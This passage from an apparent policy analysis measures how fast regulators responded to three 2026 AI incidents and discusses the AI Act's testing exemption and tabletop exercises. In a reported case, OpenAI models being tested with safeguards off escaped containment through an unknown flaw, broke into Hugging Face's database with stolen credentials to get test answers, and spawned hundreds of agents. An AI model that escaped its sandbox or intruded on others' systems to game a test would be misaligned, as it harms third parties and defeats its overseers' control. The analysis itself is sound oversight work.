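Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Meanwhile, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for such models, was having trouble getting access, as were its outside evaluators. In late July, The Next Web described the problem as months old. The Commission promised a blueprint for "structured access". Virkkunen told Parliament that companies would have to grant access where necessary once the Office's powers began in August, 117 days after the Mythos announcement. An auditor who recorded only whether "the EU" had been offered access would answer yes and miss the AI Office's difficulty in getting it.

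The developer's consent may not be enough either. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that American export restrictions stopped Mythos over worries about its cyber capabilities. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July to discuss American control over access to frontier models. Anthropic has made more than one Mythos model, so an auditor would have to check which version the restrictions covered before counting them as a response to the April announcement.

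### Hugging Face: over before anyone knew

OpenAI (2026) published an account of the July intrusion and kept updating it. The company was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of about 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software bug into a working attack. It had switched off safeguards that normally stop such behaviour. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an intermediary program. They got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that program. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, and used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to get into its production database. They also used accounts on four other services. ECO reports that the two models had generated more than 700 agents.

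Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's team contacted them. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated the more capable of its two models, a research prototype, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. No authority could have acted in time to stop this attack, but authorities could still check whether other developers' models could escape in the same way, warn possible victims and decide whether anyone had broken the law.

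Their responses varied a good deal:

- Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train to be able to throttle them or shut them down. This was a proposal, so it doesn't count as a change in the rules.
- On 23 July the FBI declined to comment, as Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported.
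- On 31 July Commission officials said they were in contact with both companies. On the same day Thailand's cybersecurity agency published a public notice, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).
- On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
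- On 16 October three American agencies, including CAISI, published their voluntary practices for handling such events.

People disagree about when the EU found out. Brando Benifei, who leads Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said that both companies had told them privately before going public. Both accounts can be true, since a company that briefs the Commission hasn't necessarily briefed MEPs. But if the officials are right, timing the Commission's response from the public disclosure makes it look faster than it was, because the Commission knew about OpenAI's role before 21 July.

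It is also debatable which of the Commission's steps was the first formal one. The August requests went to many companies. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, they covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That is relevant to what happened at Hugging Face but not specifically about it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission asked both companies about the episodes in October, while Virkkunen dated its incident-specific questions to 6 November. The interval is therefore 39 days if measured to the August requests, between 77 and 107 if measured to October, or 113 if measured to 6 November.

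The FTC's 90 days, by contrast, overstate how long the agency took to first respond. They run to its demand for documents, but it had already confirmed an investigation by 30 September.

### Does the AI Act cover an escaped test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service, so that developers can experiment without treating every prototype as a product. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) points out that nobody knew how to apply it to a contained test that became a real attack.

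Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its controlled environment. The Commission leans towards Uuk's view, but its reasoning has varied:

- In September it told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.
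- In October an official told Euronews, as Bot Mutiny relays, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.
- In December people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

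The Office could act before a model escapes if internal use counts as placement on the market, but it would have to wait for damage if only the effects on the EU market count. Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption really covered escapes.

The exemption may also cover less of this case than the debate suggests. OpenAI described only one of the two models as "pre-release". The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was its flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for models not yet on the market probably doesn't cover it.

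### The intervals side by side

Each entry names the authority, because another one may have acted earlier without saying so.

| Step | Grok, from 1 January | Mythos, from 7 April | Hugging Face, from 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | 9 days or less: Indonesia | No firm date | 15 days: Commission |
| Formal step | 11 days: Ofcom; 30 or less: Commission; 33: ICO | Not applicable, as nobody alleged a breach | 39 days: Commission's general requests; 90: FTC demand; 113: Commission's specific questions |
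| Binding measure | 9 days: Indonesia's block | About four months or less: US export restrictions | None from the Commission after about 140 days |
| Change in the rules | 335 days: EU ban | 56 days: US executive order on cyber testing, if Mythos prompted it | No change to the EU's testing exemption after about 140 days |

For Anthropic's own incidents, counting from 30 July, the Commission's statement took one day, its general requests 25 and its specific questions 99.

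On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The first binding measure will take more than about 140 days, but nobody yet knows how much more. Statisticians call such an interval "censored". Auditors who leave out censored intervals and average the rest will make a slow authority look fast, because the slowest cases are the ones still open. Suppose an authority took 10, 20 and 60 days to act on three incidents and has not acted on two others after 200 days. The average of the finished cases is 30 days, but the median of all five is 60 and will stay there however long the open cases last.

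### Missing powers, missing access and choice

A long interval can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. For the first 17 of the 39 days before its first requests, the AI Office had no power to compel anyone, because its powers began on 2 August. The SME trade group quoted by Tech Policy Press on 30 July complained that Europe's response had been "silence", but at that point the Commission could do little more than make a statement. The Office spent the other 22 days preparing letters to more than 30 companies, which is not slow. The dispute over the testing exemption also concerns powers, since an official who doubts that a law applies has a good reason to hesitate before using it.

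In the Mythos case, the Office lacked access as well as powers. Its British counterpart had no legal powers either, but it had an agreement with Anthropic and people ready to test the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that the gap between policymaking and technology was among the widest ever. In Brussels, staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement, and the AI Office was still building the technical know-how it needed.

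The same interviews suggest that the Commission's response was a matter of choice. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. Axel Voss said the Commission was failing to keep pace with AI, its working methods didn't suit such fast developments, and enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted. His criticism is harder to dismiss as party politics because he belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, but he had also wanted a much larger AI Office from the start.

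According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that "the first actions are always requests for information" and that investigations can follow. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, in which case even a prompt demand might get a poor answer. This helps explain how long an investigation takes, but not why the specific questions waited until November. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents in July, and from 2 August the Office could have asked how many there had been and whether any had affected the EU. Perhaps it wanted to read the first replies, or its lawyers were still working on the exemption. Euronews reported that the Office had first judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, which would also have taken time. Of all the delays in these three cases, this one looks most like a choice, though internal drafts would show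 whether it was.

In the Grok case, the Commission opened a formal investigation within a month, when it had an established law, a team that already supervised X and evidence anyone could see. That speed makes it harder to argue that the Commission is simply slow.

### Where the method can mislead

Auditors should not score responses on speed alone, because a fast response can be a bad one and legislators need time to word a ban well. A ban limited to apps designed to undress people in images would miss a general chatbot such as Grok, while a ban on any system capable of doing this could cover ordinary photo editors. Indonesia's block was the earliest response in the table, but a block also takes a tool away from people who were using it harmlessly. For each dated step, an auditor should ask what changed as a result, for example whether OpenAI tightened its test environment because of a regulator's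 question or had already done so.

Judging authorities by their response times also rewards them for focusing on whatever is in the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all the Commission's enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. An authority that dropped a slow inquiry into biological risks to respond to an incident in the news would shorten its response times but might leave the public less safe.

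Three events are too few to rate any authority, and these three differ in almost every respect. They also became famous, which gave authorities strong reasons to respond. A sample of minor incidents would be a harder test, but it would be difficult to draw because many incidents may go unreported, as the AI Act's Scientific Panel told Virkkunen. MLex reported that another hack involving OpenAI's models, this time of a German website, had come to light around the start of September. That hack may have happened well before it became public, so the Commission's pace may not be to blame.

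Incident databases don't solve this problem. When Virkkunen and other officials warned in August about models escaping from tests, OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) classed the news as a "hazard" because the article it analysed mentioned no actual harm. Hugging Face had been hacked six weeks earlier, and an auditor who selected incidents by category could have missed the connection between the hack and the warning.

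Finally, authorities may act privately. The FBI refused to comment, so it may be running a large investigation or none. The Commission was in private contact with OpenAI before its first public statement, and those contacts may have achieved more than its letters. An auditor with access to the files could add a private clock, which would start when the company told the authority and stop at the authority's first action. If the private clock is much longer than the public one, the authority is waiting for publicity before it acts.

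### Rehearsing an incident

Authorities don't have to wait for real incidents to produce evidence. In a tabletop exercise, officials sit together and work through an invented emergency while a facilitator feeds them news and observers write down what they decide and when. For the AI Office, a morning might go like this:

1. At 9:00 a hosting company reports that an AI agent has broken into its servers. Nobody knows whose it is.
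2. At 9:40 a developer phones to say that the agent may be an unreleased model from one of its tests.
3. At 10:15 the developer's lawyers refuse to hand over the logs, citing the testing exemption.
4. At 11:00 a second developer reports something similar, and a journalist calls.

The observers time how long the team takes to put someone in charge, decide whether the Act applies, draft a demand that would survive a challenge, and warn other developers. They also note who was missing. An exercise like this in the spring of 2026 could have exposed the argument over the exemption while there were still months to settle it.

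Exercises avoid some of the problems with real incidents. The organisers know exactly when the incident began, can give the same scenario to several authorities, and can repeat it a year later with the details changed.

People behave differently in a tabletop exercise because nothing is at stake. Ordering a recall is easier when the model is imaginary and no minister is worrying about American tariffs. A tabletop exercise also tests decisions more than technical skill. To test skill, the organisers could give the authority's staff realistic logs containing hidden signs of an escape and see whether they find them. Some exercises should come without warning, because an authority that knows the date and theme can prepare just for that exercise, as countries prepared for FATF's assessors.

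Governments have run a few exercises for AI incidents. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held one with AI companies and other agencies in June 2024 and a second that September, then used the lessons in an information-sharing playbook published in January 2025. The scenarios covered cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which are similar to the events of 2026 but not the same as a developer losing control of its own model. Even the top tiers for joint exercises in the World Internet Conference's assessment don't require an exercise about a frontier model.

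An auditor shouldn't give an authority credit just for holding an exercise. In the COVID-19 data, countries that scored well for exercising their response plans did not have statistically significantly lower death rates than other countries. It is more useful to check whether the problems found in one exercise recur in the next. If the lawyers took three hours to agree on a legal basis in March and still haven't agreed after three hours in September, the authority hasn't fixed the delay.
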